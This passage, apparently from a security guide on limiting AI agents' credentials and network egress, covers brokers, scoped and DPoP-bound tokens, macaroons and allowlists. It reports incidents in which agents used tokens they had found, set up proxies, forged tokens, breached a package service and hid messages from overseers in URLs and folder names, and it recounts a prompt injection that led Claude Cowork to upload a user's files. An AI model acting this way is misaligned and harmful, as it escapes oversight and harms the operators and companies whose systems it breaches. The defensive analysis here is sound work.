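| Unauthorized use of a credential succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |
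| Median HTTP time | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms |
| Median SSH time | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms |

The HTTP result is expected, since the agent can't print a key it doesn't have. The tests provide no evidence that CapSeal reduces unauthorized use, because none of the attempts succeeded even without it. The tests also used fixed prompts and scripted programs, not an agent that kept looking for a way around the rules.

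CapSeal added 0.149 milliseconds to a typical HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. These measurements used local servers and an SSH connection that was already open. Even so, the delay would be negligible next to the time an agent spends waiting for its model, so speed is not a good reason to give the agent the key.

### What the agent can still do without the key

A broker stops the agent from copying a key, so the agent cannot share the key with other agents or use it after the session ends. The agent can still request any action that both the policy and the credential allow. *Caging the Agents* likewise notes that whoever compromises an agent gets access to the proxy but not to the keys.

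In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the broker sold by their company, Corvic, reduces each threat. They score threats by likelihood times impact, with a maximum of 25. By their estimate, the broker lowers the threat of an agent finding a credential in its environment from 20 to 4, but the threat from a credential with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are the vendor's own judgments, though it had little reason to understate the benefit.

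In the PocketOS incident, a broker that checked only the host would have added the hosting token to the agent's request to delete the database. A rule that permitted only domain management would have blocked that request.

GitHub's system lets agents read from GitHub as they work but holds their proposed changes until they exit. It then checks the type and number of changes and removes secrets and other unwanted content. For example, a workflow could allow at most three pull requests per run. This works well for pull requests, which can wait, but less well for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous change.

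Other people can also use a key through the agent. Anthropic warns that anyone in a Slack channel can ask Claude to act with the credentials assigned to that channel, even if they have no account on the service. It recommends a dedicated account for Claude instead of an employee's login, so that administrators can limit and revoke its access separately.

### Credentials that the agent brings itself

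A broker can hide only the secrets it stores. To contain the 14 Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found, it would have had to block the destination or remove the tokens from requests.

Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was Anthropic's own API, and Cowork needs that API to work.

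Anthropic's new proxy accepts requests to that API only if they carry the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent that gained full control of the machine might be able to disable it.

Other products vary in how they treat a key the agent supplies. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, for instance, removes such keys from model requests that go through its router.

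| Product and request | Treatment of a key supplied by the agent |
|---|---|
| Docker, HTTPS to a service with a stored credential | Overwrites the authentication header |
| Docker, plain HTTP | Does not strip the key |
| Infisical, host with no matching rule | Forwards the request unchanged by default |
| NVIDIA OpenShell, model requests through its router | Removes the key and adds the real one |
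| CapSeal, HTTP | Rejects authorization headers from the agent |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's API | Rejects any key except its own session token |

Docker's network rules still apply to plain HTTP, so an agent that finds a key can use it over HTTP only at a permitted host. Replacing a header also doesn't affect a password in the body of a request, such as a login form. The operator can reduce both risks by permitting fewer destinations.

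### All the secrets in one place

A broker gathers an organization's keys into one service that has to process whatever the agent sends. Hugging Face had 136 production keys in a single object, which shows how much a thief can gain from such a collection. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case from June 2024, when Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications.

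Brokers are also fairly new code. Anthropic found that the established software in its products, such as virtual machines and system-call filters, held up well, but its custom proxy failed. Ghosh ran automated tests that fed malformed input to several parts of Tracekit Box, including the broker, and fixed the nine problems they found.

Operators can limit what a compromised broker exposes. Anthropic keeps Claude Tag's credentials in a store separate from the proxy, which fetches each credential when needed. Docker can store a reference to a password manager instead of the key itself. An attacker who controlled the proxy could probably still request keys through it, but would not automatically get a copy of them all. Docker also lets users assign a key to one sandbox, although keys for services are available to all sandboxes by default.

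The storage behind the broker matters too. On Linux computers without a keychain, Docker saves secrets in a file protected by file permissions and displays a notice saying so. Another program that can read the file can take the keys without using the broker.

### Signs of a faulty setup

In a working setup, a search of the sandbox finds placeholders but no real keys. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing environment variables by setting a dummy variable for each kind of secret name and checking that none of them reaches the agent's commands. Even careful researchers can miss exposed keys. The harness in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of whether coding agents respect boundaries, restricted the agents' network access and user rights but left API keys from four companies in every agent's environment.

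Home directories are another common source of leaked credentials. An audit of the healthcare fleet before the broker was introduced found keys in shell startup files, world-readable configuration files and project settings. GitHub gives its agents a read-only view of the whole host disk and covers selected folders with empty ones, so agents could still read any folder that GitHub forgot to cover. Tracekit Box leaves known types of credential file out of the agent's workspace and does not start if any remaining file contains a secret that the broker holds.

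Replies can expose secrets as well, for example when an error message repeats the request's headers. Docker masks the custom secrets it inserted, including several encoded forms, when they appear in replies. However, it warns that it does not inspect messages sent over WebSocket (a kind of continuous connection) or catch a secret that a service has split into pieces.

Kenney and colleagues tested for such leaks by sending requests to three sites that repeat whatever they receive. None of the replies contained the secret, and a broken connection doesn't explain this, because an authenticated request to GitHub worked. All 16 of their security checks passed, but they did not test redirects or whether an agent could capture a refreshed OAuth token. One connection failed because the broker put the key in a header when the service expected it in the URL. The failure exposed nothing, but a frustrated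 user might paste the key into the sandbox.

Logs can leak secrets, but they can also help show when an agent has found one. Docker warns that a key typed directly into a command ends up in the shell's history. Infisical's log, which the user has to turn on, marks each request as brokered, passed through, blocked or failed. If a passed-through request succeeds at a service that requires a login, the agent has probably found a credential somewhere else. However, Infisical leaves passed-through requests out of the log unless the user asks for more detail.

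## Issuing narrow, short-lived and holder-bound tokens

An agent behind a broker can still request anything the stored token permits, and a flaw in the broker may expose the token. The issuer can reduce the damage in both cases by narrowing the token's scope (what it permits) and audience (which services accept it), shortening its lifetime, and making it work only for its rightful holder.

Suppose the agent on the developer's laptop has to publish a new version of one package, `shop-ui`. Anyone who copied the developer's permanent publishing token could publish any of the company's packages from anywhere. A better token would allow publishing only `shop-ui`, to one registry, for ten minutes, and would work only with a private key that the broker holds.

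*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on Cloudflare's blog, argues for this approach in general. It favors giving the agent less access, "so there is less to judge in the first place," whereas much current work tries to make each access decision smarter.

### Scope and audience

OAuth, the usual system for access tokens on the web, traditionally expresses scope as a list of words such as `read` or `publish`. Each service decides what its words mean, and the meanings are often broad. RFC 9396, an internet standard, adds a more precise format called rich authorization requests. A program can use it to request a particular action on particular data, such as a payment of a fixed amount to one merchant. For `shop-ui`, the request could specify the package, the version and publishing as the only action. The standard only provides the format, so the registry still has to define and enforce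 these fields.

A token with a precise scope may still allow too much use in total. If it permits reading customer records, an agent can read one record or all of them, and each request looks equally legitimate. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list limits on cumulative use among the main unsolved problems of agent authorization.

A token's audience, the service it is meant for, matters when several services trust the same issuer. If the package registry and the company's code host both accept tokens from one login service, a compromised registry could take the token it receives and use it at the code host. RFC 8707, on resource indicators, lets a program tell the issuer which service it wants to contact. The issuer can then mark the token for that service, and other services should refuse it.

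*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) calls audience restrictions "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments", even with RFC 8707, and describes tying each token to its holder as simpler and more robust. This is reasonable for an ordinary app, where the main worry is a thief. But an agent may misuse a token it rightfully holds, and an audience restriction limits where it can use that token, while tying the token to the agent does not.

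### Exchanging a broad credential for a narrow one

A harness often starts with a credential that is too powerful, such as the developer's login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can present one token to an issuing service and receive another. The harness could keep the developer's login outside the sandbox and exchange it for a new token at the start of each task.

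Silverlock explains that the new token can have a narrower scope and audience, but the issuing server's policy determines whether it does. An exchange can also give an agent more access. In June, a flaw in OpenAI's package service let agents exchange an ordinary credential for an administrator's. In July, Hugging Face's cluster issued tokens for its powerful storage software to agents that held only a node's identity. A service that exchanges tokens therefore needs a strict rule about what it may issue and as much protection as the most powerful token it can produce.

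An exchanged token can also record who is acting for whom. The `act` field identifies the current agent and can include earlier agents nested inside it, so an investigator could see that the developer's coding agent had passed work to a testing agent. In practice, the records are inconsistent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, attributes this to OAuth's token formats having no common way to represent these relationships.

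These records work best when the agent acts for one person. Silverlock describes an agent in a team's channel that acts for Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. If the agent answers Bob using revenue data it read for Alice, it leaks that data. If it uses only what both may see, it becomes much less useful. Silverlock does not know of a widely deployed system that fully solves this. Separate tokens for Alice and Bob would control what the agent can fetch for each, but not what it repeats from an earlier conversation.

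### A DPoP request, step by step

Two OAuth standards make a token usable only by a program that holds a particular private key. With certificate-bound tokens, defined in RFC 8705, a program proves its identity with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection. The token contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of that certificate, and the service checks that the two match. DPoP puts the proof in the web request instead, so it also works where client certificates are awkward to use, such as in a browser.

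With DPoP, the broker could publish `shop-ui` as follows:

1. The broker creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It sends the issuer a request for a token, along with a short signed message called a proof, which contains the public key.
2. The issuer checks the signature and returns a token tied to a hash of the public key.
3. The broker prepares the upload and signs a new proof for this one request.
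4. The registry receives the token and the proof, and checks both before it accepts the package.

The main part of the second proof might look like this:

```
{
  "jti": "a long random identifier",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://registry.example/packages/shop-ui",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "ath": "hash of the access token"
}
```

The registry verifies the signature with the public key in the proof. It then checks that the method and address match the request, that the timestamp is recent, and that `ath` matches the token. Finally, it checks that the issuer tied the token to that public key.

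If the token leaks through a log and an agent posts it on a message board, a second agent that sends the token alone will be refused, because the request has no proof. The second agent could sign a proof with its own key, but that key would not match the token.

If the agent has also copied one of the broker's proofs, it can send another request to the same address with the same method until the registry stops accepting the proof. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting each proof for only seconds or minutes. A registry can prevent this reuse by remembering the identifiers of proofs it has already seen, although that may be impractical if it runs on several servers that do not share records.

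Holder-bound tokens protect against theft only if the service checks that the sender holds the key. A service that accepts both DPoP and bearer tokens has to reject a DPoP token that arrives as an ordinary bearer token. But Fett and colleagues expect that a service unaware of DPoP would accept it, because such services generally ignore token fields they do not recognize. An operator could therefore switch to holder-bound tokens and a thief could still use them as bearer tokens at those services.

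A partial solution is to bind only the refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. The services don't need to change, and a copied refresh token is useless without the key it is bound to. A copied access token still works, but only until it expires.

### When a copied token still works

DPoP does not help if the thief can copy the private key along with the token, for instance because both are in the same folder. Special hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use the key there.

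Fett and colleagues describe how an attacker who runs code alongside the legitimate program can get new proofs signed for as long as the program is online. The attacker can also get proofs signed in advance, with future timestamps, and use them elsewhere later. A service can block these pre-signed proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. In some cases the attacker can also start a new login in the background and tie the resulting tokens to their own key.

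Holder-bound tokens would have partly protected Hugging Face in July. The agents used many of its credentials from machines at other companies, where they would not have had the keys that bound tokens require. But they also controlled Hugging Face's own workers, and OpenAI reports that a script on those workers fetched new commands every five seconds. The agents could have used that script to sign proofs or send requests from the workers. Their access would then have depended on the compromised workers, so Hugging Face could have ended it by shutting them down, without first finding every copied token.

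If a token's private key is in the sandbox, the agent can use it, and binding the token to that key only protects against outsiders. Silverlock therefore keeps the key in the harness and never gives it to the model. Silverlock also points out that a DPoP proof does not cover a request's body or the query parameters in its URL. The harness therefore has to freeze the whole request before approving it and then send exactly that version. Otherwise an agent might get approval to publish one file and replace it with another.

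### Macaroons and restrictions that stay

With OAuth, a program that wants a narrower token has to ask an issuer for one. Macaroons, which researchers mostly at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

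Suppose the registry issues a macaroon and keeps the secret key K:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 4711")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "package = shop-ui")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 10:10")
```

The broker receives the identifier "token 4711" with the code s0. It adds the restriction to `shop-ui`, computes s1 using s0 as the key, and gives the agent the identifier, the restriction and s1. The agent can add a time limit, compute s2 using s1 as the key, and pass the text and s2 to a helper program. The agent cannot remove the restriction to `shop-ui`, because it would need s0, which it cannot get from s1. When the registry receives the macaroon, it recomputes the chain from K, compares the last code with the one it received, and checks every restriction.

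This is attenuation for a string of characters. The wrappers in an object-capability system need a running program between the agent and the resource, whereas a macaroon includes its own restrictions, so a copy on a message board has the same limits. But a basic macaroon is still a bearer token, and anyone can use that copy until it expires. (A restriction can also require separate proof from another service, such as confirmation that a certain user is logged in.)

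The broker has to keep the original token out of the sandbox, because an agent that has it can use it without the added restrictions. The registry also has to be able to enforce each restriction, and should reject any token with a restriction it does not recognize.

### Capability tokens for agents

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) extends this idea to groups of agents from different companies. Its tokens use public-key signatures, so a service can check one without sharing a secret with the issuer.

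In one example, a user planning a trip to Paris gives a coordinating agent a token with a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token for up to $1,500, which lets it reserve seats but not pay for them. Each token is linked to the one above it, so an airline can follow the chain back to the user and check that no agent passed on more authority than it had. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes these tokens and issues new ones that permit payment of specific amounts.

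The proposal keeps the signing keys in a separate "wallet", outside the model's context. Subramanian and Sengupta say this prevents the model from leaking a private key if the software is secure. One remaining risk they list is that signed credentials may still pass through the model's conversation unless the wallet sends them directly to the service.

Checking that permission to "manage bookings" is narrower than permission to "arrange travel" is harder than checking that $1,500 is less than $5,000. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge in a footnote that such comparisons depend on the domain. Each service would need its own rules, and a mistake in them could let an agent gain access as it delegates. Their design also makes proof that the sender is the intended agent optional, and a service that skips it would treat the tokens as bearer tokens. Subramanian and Sengupta report no tests of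 the system.

Silverlock describes a design for a single organization. Administrators write a template for each kind of task, and each run of the agent gets a token that cannot grant more access than the template allows or outlast the task. In the example, an agent that compares financial ledgers has ten minutes to read a payment processor's report and two ledgers, then post a summary in a fixed format to one channel.

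The agent's access can only shrink during the task. It may contact the payment processor's support service at first, but it loses this permission before the harness gives it the confidential report. When the agent later reads a ledger containing a hidden instruction to send the account history to support, both the harness and the network block the transfer. An ordinary token cannot narrow access this way by itself, because its scope is fixed until it expires. The harness, the network and the service that approves requests must all track what the agent has read, and Silverlock notes that neither token exchange nor DPoP provides for this.

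### One credential for 54 clusters

The figures from the Hugging Face intrusion allow a comparison between limiting a credential's scope and limiting its lifetime. According to OpenAI, an agent used the connector credential shared by Hugging Face's clusters to list about 54 destinations. Nobody has confirmed that the agents could have controlled all 54, so that number is best treated as an upper limit.

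If each cluster had accepted only its own credential, a thief with one credential could have entered only one of the 54 clusters. This assumes Hugging Face would not have stored all 54 credentials together.

If Hugging Face had kept the shared credential but made it expire after an hour, the agents could still have reached all 54 clusters. According to Hugging Face, whose account trackr.live also cites, the agents had administrator rights on two clusters within one second. At that rate, 54 clusters would take 27 seconds. Even at a minute per cluster, the agents would have finished in 54 minutes. With a five-minute lifetime, which Subramanian and Sengupta suggest as one option for their tokens, the agents would still have had enough time if each cluster took five seconds.

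According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, investigators reconstructed 7,677 actions from July 11, the busiest day. That is an average of about 320 an hour, or 27 every five minutes, and the agents were surely faster at times.

| Credential | Clusters one copy could open | How long the copy works | Actions in that time, at the July 11 average |
|---|---|---|---|
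| Shared, no expiry | Up to 54 | Until someone revokes it | No limit |
| Shared, one hour | Up to 54 | 1 hour | 320 |
| Shared, five minutes | Up to 54 | 5 minutes | 27 |
| One per cluster, no expiry | 1 | Until someone revokes it | No limit |
| One per cluster, one hour | 1 | 1 hour | 320 |

Expiry stops an intruder only if the intruder cannot get a new token, and the agents controlled machines that received fresh credentials as part of their normal work. A one-hour token would have expired twelve times during the intrusion, which by OpenAI's account took just under 13 hours from the first command on a single worker to administrator access on several clusters. Hugging Face reported that the agents read its store of keys at 20:23, so a one-hour credential from that moment would have been useless by midnight. But OpenAI reported that an agent read the connector's credential shortly before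 midnight and used it around midnight.

Against a fast agent already inside, a credential's scope limits the damage far more than its lifetime does. Lifetime matters more for credentials that leaked some time ago. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets it had found to be valid in 2022 and reported that 64% still worked in January 2026. If those secrets had expired after an hour, almost none would have been usable by the time an agent found them.

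An issuer can also limit how many times a credential works, and this limit holds no matter how fast the agent acts. A single-use key for Hugging Face's VPN is one example.

### Matching permissions to the task

Few administrators have time to decide what each task's token should permit. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a small language model could read a task's description before the agent starts and predict which permissions the task needs.

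Noyan trained the classifier on 500 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments and tested it on another 100. A language model had labeled each task with the permissions it required, from a list of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. An expert who labeled tasks independently agreed almost perfectly with the model's labels.

Each department has a fixed limit on what its agents may ever do, the classifier selects permissions for the task, and a set of rules removes dangerous combinations of permissions. For example, one rule stops most agents that can read a database from sending web requests.

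To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points.

| Controls | Average points left per task | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 15 permissions granted | 31.00 | 0% |
| Department limits | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% |
| Department limits and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% |
| All three controls | 4.85 | 84.4% |

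The starting point of 31 makes the system look somewhat better than it should, since few companies would give every agent every permission. Department limits are a more realistic baseline, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under those limits. The classifier has only 355 million parameters and took about fourteen minutes to train on one modest GPU.

The score also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake. Adding the department limits to the classifier appears to remove another 0.2% of the exposure, but this reduction came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. Together, the limits and the classifier withheld a necessary permission in 23 of the 100 tasks.

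Unnecessary permissions made up only about half a point of the remaining 4.85 points. The tasks required the rest, so even a perfect classifier could not have removed it without stopping the work. About a third of the excess risk came from a single permission to read databases, which covered both trivial and confidential data. Noyan concludes that splitting such broad permissions would now help more than improving the classifier.

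The rules on combinations added nothing because the classifier never left a forbidden pair in place. Noyan then removed the classifier to see what would happen if an attacker got past it. Without it, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and did not change it in the other three.

All the tasks were harmless, so the test did not measure how the system performs under attack. The classifier depends on the task description, and Noyan expects it to grant too much if someone has tampered with that text. Its training data also came from the same six departments as the test, so it may do worse at another company. However, an agent that starts to misbehave during a task cannot change a decision the classifier made before the task began.

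A more basic problem is that the points measure only what each permission directly allows, not the further access it can lead to. At Hugging Face, permission to read one object in a store gave the agents 136 production keys, yet it would have scored at most three points on Noyan's scale. An 84% reduction in points therefore does not mean an 84% reduction in the harm an agent could do, although Noyan describes the measure roughly that way.

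### Other people's tokens and stolen signing keys

A credential "absent from an agent's context cannot be misused", as Noyan writes, but the agent may find another. Even if OpenAI had given its agents perfectly scoped tokens in July, the 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset would have worked just as well, because Hugging Face and its users controlled the scope and lifetime of those tokens. Companies that issue tokens can limit the damage from such leaks, for example by making tokens expire unless the user chooses otherwise.

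A stolen signing key defeats all four limits. A service that checks only a token's signature accepts whatever the token contains, so the thief can write in a wide scope, another audience and a later expiry date, or bind the token to the thief's own key so that it passes DPoP's checks. When a token expires, the thief can make another. OpenAI notes that the agents that regained administrator access to its package service on July 19 therefore didn't need to maintain a hidden foothold there.

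An organization can reduce this risk by using a separate signing key for each service, so that a thief with one key can forge tokens for only that service. It can also require services to check each token with the issuer, which OAuth calls token introspection. This catches a forgery only if the issuer looks for the token in its own records, because the signature will be valid. Introspection also adds a network request to each check, and developers who want to avoid the delay will be tempted to cache the result for a while.

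## Controlling where the agent's traffic can go

A leaked token is useless to an agent that cannot contact the service that accepts it. Egress control therefore restricts where traffic leaving the sandbox may go and what it may carry. It matters most for credentials that the harness did not issue, because the operator has almost no other defense against them. OpenAI could not narrow the scope of the 14 Hugging Face tokens its agents found in July, but it ran the network that the agents had to cross to use them. The same applies to accounts that agents register for themselves.

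A stolen token still works for anyone whose traffic to the service isn't blocked, including any agent that needs the service for another reason. The developer's agent has to reach GitHub to open its pull request, so blocking GitHub to stop the use of stolen tokens also blocks the pull request.

### No network

Credentials for outside services don't work in a sandbox with no network access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a similar setup as the default for cyber tests. The sandbox may contact only the model's API, and the keys for that API stay outside the sandbox.

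The operator then has to put everything the task needs into the sandbox beforehand. For the failing test, that means the shop's code, its libraries and perhaps a copy of a database. If something is missing, the task stalls, and the agent may not simply report the problem. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying for a long time, then tried unsuccessfully to break into the package service to get outside material.

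A leak should be easy to recognize, because any reply from outside the sandbox means something is wrong. Anthropic asks testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. It has also built a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Neither safeguard was in place during the tests with the misconfigured network, where Anthropic says it had largely relied on the configuration.

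Testing whether a sandbox can load websites doesn't show whether other traffic can get out. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that traffic may still have a way out after outbound internet access is blocked. Its example is the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code. The security company Check Point found that this sandbox blocked ordinary web requests but let another kind of traffic out. OpenAI fixed the problem on February 20, 2026, and there was no evidence of real-world abuse.

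### Allowlists of addresses and names

Most tasks need some network access, so operators usually list the permitted destinations and block the rest. A firewall can do this with numerical internet addresses. But large services change their addresses and often share them with other sites, so operators usually prefer to list names such as `github.com`. Programs look up the address for a name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. How well a list of names restricts traffic therefore depends on how well the operator controls these lookups and any connections that skip them.

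In Cloudflare's sandboxes, setting a list of allowed hosts blocks all others, and the operator can change the rules while a sandbox is running. In Cloudflare's example, the sandbox can contact GitHub and a package registry while it installs software, then loses web access before it does anything else. The harness on the developer's laptop could likewise install the shop's libraries, close the network, and only then copy in the rest of the code, along with any passwords that programmers left in it. The order matters because installing a package can run code written by strangers. With the network closed, a program outside the sandbox would have to open the pull request at the end.

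An allowlist stops the agent from using a found token at any service that is not on the list, but it doesn't restrict which tokens the agent uses at the listed services. If the list includes GitHub, the agent can use any GitHub token it finds, whoever it belongs to.

An allowlist that is too long may cause no visible trouble, because the log shows only visits to approved names, whereas operators soon hear about one that is too short because requests fail and people complain. Wildcards make this worse. Cloudflare's allowlists accept them, and a wildcard that covers every subdomain of a hosting company also covers sites that strangers, or the agent, can create there.

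### Rules on methods and paths

A proxy that reads each request can be more selective than an allowlist. It might let the agent download files from one folder on a server but refuse uploads, logins and everything else. Like a credential broker, the proxy has to decrypt HTTPS, and someone has to write rules for each service. The proxy can also reject any login header it did not add itself, which is the most direct defense against an agent using a credential it found for a permitted service. Anthropic now protects its own API this way from keys that Claude Cowork finds.

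A read-only rule does not stop information from leaving, because the agent chooses the web address it requests and can write a message into it. OpenAI found agents doing much the same in training, encoding messages to other agents in web addresses on a shared index page. Such a message could easily contain a token.

After agents crashed the package service in July, OpenAI restricted the types of request they could make to the rebuilt version. On July 6, the service refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. The refusals were a sign that the rule worked, but also that something was still trying to get out. About 35 hours later, an agent got through by another route.

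When rules on methods and paths fail, the log may show very long addresses, unusually frequent requests or large transfers, but none of these proves misuse. On July 12, for example, an agent used the package service to bring the stolen 731-megabyte CyberGym file into OpenAI's environment, but package services routinely carry large files.

### Live caches and stored copies

A cache keeps copies of pages or packages so that agents can read them without visiting the original site. A live cache fetches whatever it does not already have, so it is a proxy. Other caches are stored copies, which contain only what somebody saved in advance and never contact the original site.

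Before July, some of OpenAI's research workloads had access to a live system called WebCache. OpenAI intended it to provide internet content under central controls, but it also forwarded write requests. Someone who knew only the system's name would probably have assumed that agents could not publish anything through it. On May 26, agents used six Hugging Face tokens they had found, sending their write requests through WebCache. They then used the web proxy they had created on Hugging Face's servers to set up a second one under another account.

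Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI has since switched its models to a saved version of the web during training. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), OpenAI saves and indexes real pages and uses them for all reinforcement learning on its frontier models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A token the agent finds in a stored copy is useless there because no service is present to accept it.

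The operator has to save the web pages in advance, and any task that needs a missing page or today's news will fail. The operator could detect a leak in the sandbox if the agent quoted something published after the copy was made. The saved pages may also include tokens that people exposed on the live pages. An agent could not use these tokens from inside the sandbox, but it could write them into its results, where another agent with more access might find them.

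The table applies these levels to an agent that finds a Hugging Face token with write permission, assuming that each control works as designed and the agent cannot bypass it.

| Control | What the agent can do with the token |
|---|---|
| No network | Nothing |
| Allowlist without Hugging Face | Nothing |
| Allowlist with Hugging Face | Anything the token permits |
| Proxy that allows only downloads of one public dataset and removes login headers | Nothing that it could not do without the token |
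| Live cache that forwards every request | Anything the token permits |
| Stored copy of the web | Nothing |

### Permitted services with internet access of their own

The assumption that the agent cannot bypass the control failed in OpenAI's evaluation network. OpenAI routed package installations through its package service to make them more reliable and reduce direct contact with the internet. But the service itself needed internet access, so what the agents could reach depended on what they could get it to fetch.

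Agents first used the package service to reach the internet on May 26, six weeks before the July intrusion began. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some disallowed internet access. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. At least some people therefore knew of this failure before the intrusion, but the company did not treat it as a breach of the boundary.

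Package services are only one kind of indirect egress path. Hugging Face, which many AI developers would put on an allowlist, hosts datasets and also runs small applications for its users. The web proxy that OpenAI's agents created there in May was one of these applications, and its first recorded use was to send a search to Google. The agents also used a public screenshot website, which opened pages for them and returned images. Code hosts often run automated build jobs, like the one that the agents' draft pull request started at Hugging Face.

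Before adding a service to the allowlist, a designer needs to know whether it will fetch addresses the agent supplies or run code the agent uploads. If it will do either, the agent can reach everything the service can contact. The designer also needs to know whether the service publishes what the agent writes, because that lets information out even if the agent receives nothing back. Most services that are useful to a coding agent do at least one of these things.

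Private links can create the same problem. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, describes a network that denied outbound traffic by default and used private links to cloud services to keep the list of exceptions short. This removed many routes over the public internet, but a private link still leads to another service, and OpenAI's report on the July incident lists such links among the possible indirect paths out. OpenAI's links connected its sandboxes to a cache that could reach the internet. Hugging Face's main database also sat behind a private link, but that link kept the agents away from the database by limiting which systems could reach it.

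### Credentials passed from one run to another

Agents in separate containers can still communicate if they can all write to the same service. OpenAI's agents seem to have discovered this partly by accident. On May 8, the agent with the spreadsheet task happened to leave a file in the package service during its failed attempt. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database that it could not download. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started adding their own.

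A shared service like this undermines egress rules set for individual runs. OpenAI gave some workloads web access and denied it to others, depending on the task. Once the runs could exchange files, an agent without web access could ask for help from one that had it. In effect, every run had the network access of the least restricted one. Agents also shared methods this way, and those that reached the internet on May 26 relied partly on information from the message board.

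Credentials left in a shared service can outlast the run that found them. On July 19, agents got back into the package service using signing-key material that was in a part of its cache anyone on the network could read without logging in. Earlier agents had also left code there for forging tokens. If a designer deletes each container after a test but keeps the shared cache, some of what the agent left behind remains.

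Shared caches can also carry code between runs. On July 9, an agent replaced a trusted software image in the package service's cache with one that agents had made. If OpenAI's test system had then started a machine from that image, the machine would have run the agents' code, and the agents could also have taken any credentials it held. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

Making the service read-only for agents is difficult. After OpenAI restricted requests to the rebuilt package service, the agents put their messages in folder names instead of in files. Agents could also pass messages through an index that lists recent requests, or an error log that all runs can read. It is safer to give each run its own copy of the service and delete that copy with the run. This uses more storage and computing time, and it does not help if all the copies connect to the same writable database.

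Public services pose the same problem, and the operator can't change them. OpenAI's agents controlled their script on Hugging Face's workers through a public dataset, where they posted commands and collected results. An agent in a separate test then read four files of those results without contacting the workers itself. Others posted encrypted copies of stolen secrets for agents in other runs to download and decrypt. A filter that searches outgoing traffic for known keys would not recognize an encrypted one, so blocking the agents from the site is more reliable.

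Reducing the agents' need for outside help is also worthwhile. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it. This removes a common reason for agents to look for a way out, though it would not contain a determined agent.

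### OpenAI's revised network

OpenAI began closing these routes on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. It initially blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes, deleted the private links to WebCache and cut off access to the package service, which it later removed from the sandboxes.

The longer-term design assumes that agents will sometimes compromise a machine or a service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls meant to ensure that one such compromise alone does not give access to the internet. High-risk workloads sit behind two separate layers of network rules, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still be subject to the cluster's rules. This works only if the two layers do not share a flaw, an administrator's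 credential or a list of exceptions.

Workloads also must not be able to change the rules that apply to them. On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. A load balancer passes incoming traffic to the machines behind it, so these could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The credentials let the agents change the account's network boundary, so they did not have to break through it. OpenAI has since added controls against creating internet-facing load balancers, and says its new gateways and firewalls have further protection against changes by workloads or compromised services.

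OpenAI's August report lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but its wording suggests that several were unfinished at the time. The table separates finished measures from unfinished ones and adds later announcements.

| Measure | Status in OpenAI's accounts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the package service from research sandboxes | Done | By August |
| Ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads | In force, except for a cached service that some tasks need | August |
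| Two separate network layers for high-risk workloads | In place | August |
| Narrower outbound access across all research clusters | Under way | August |
| Isolation or replacement of the remaining supporting services | Under way | August |
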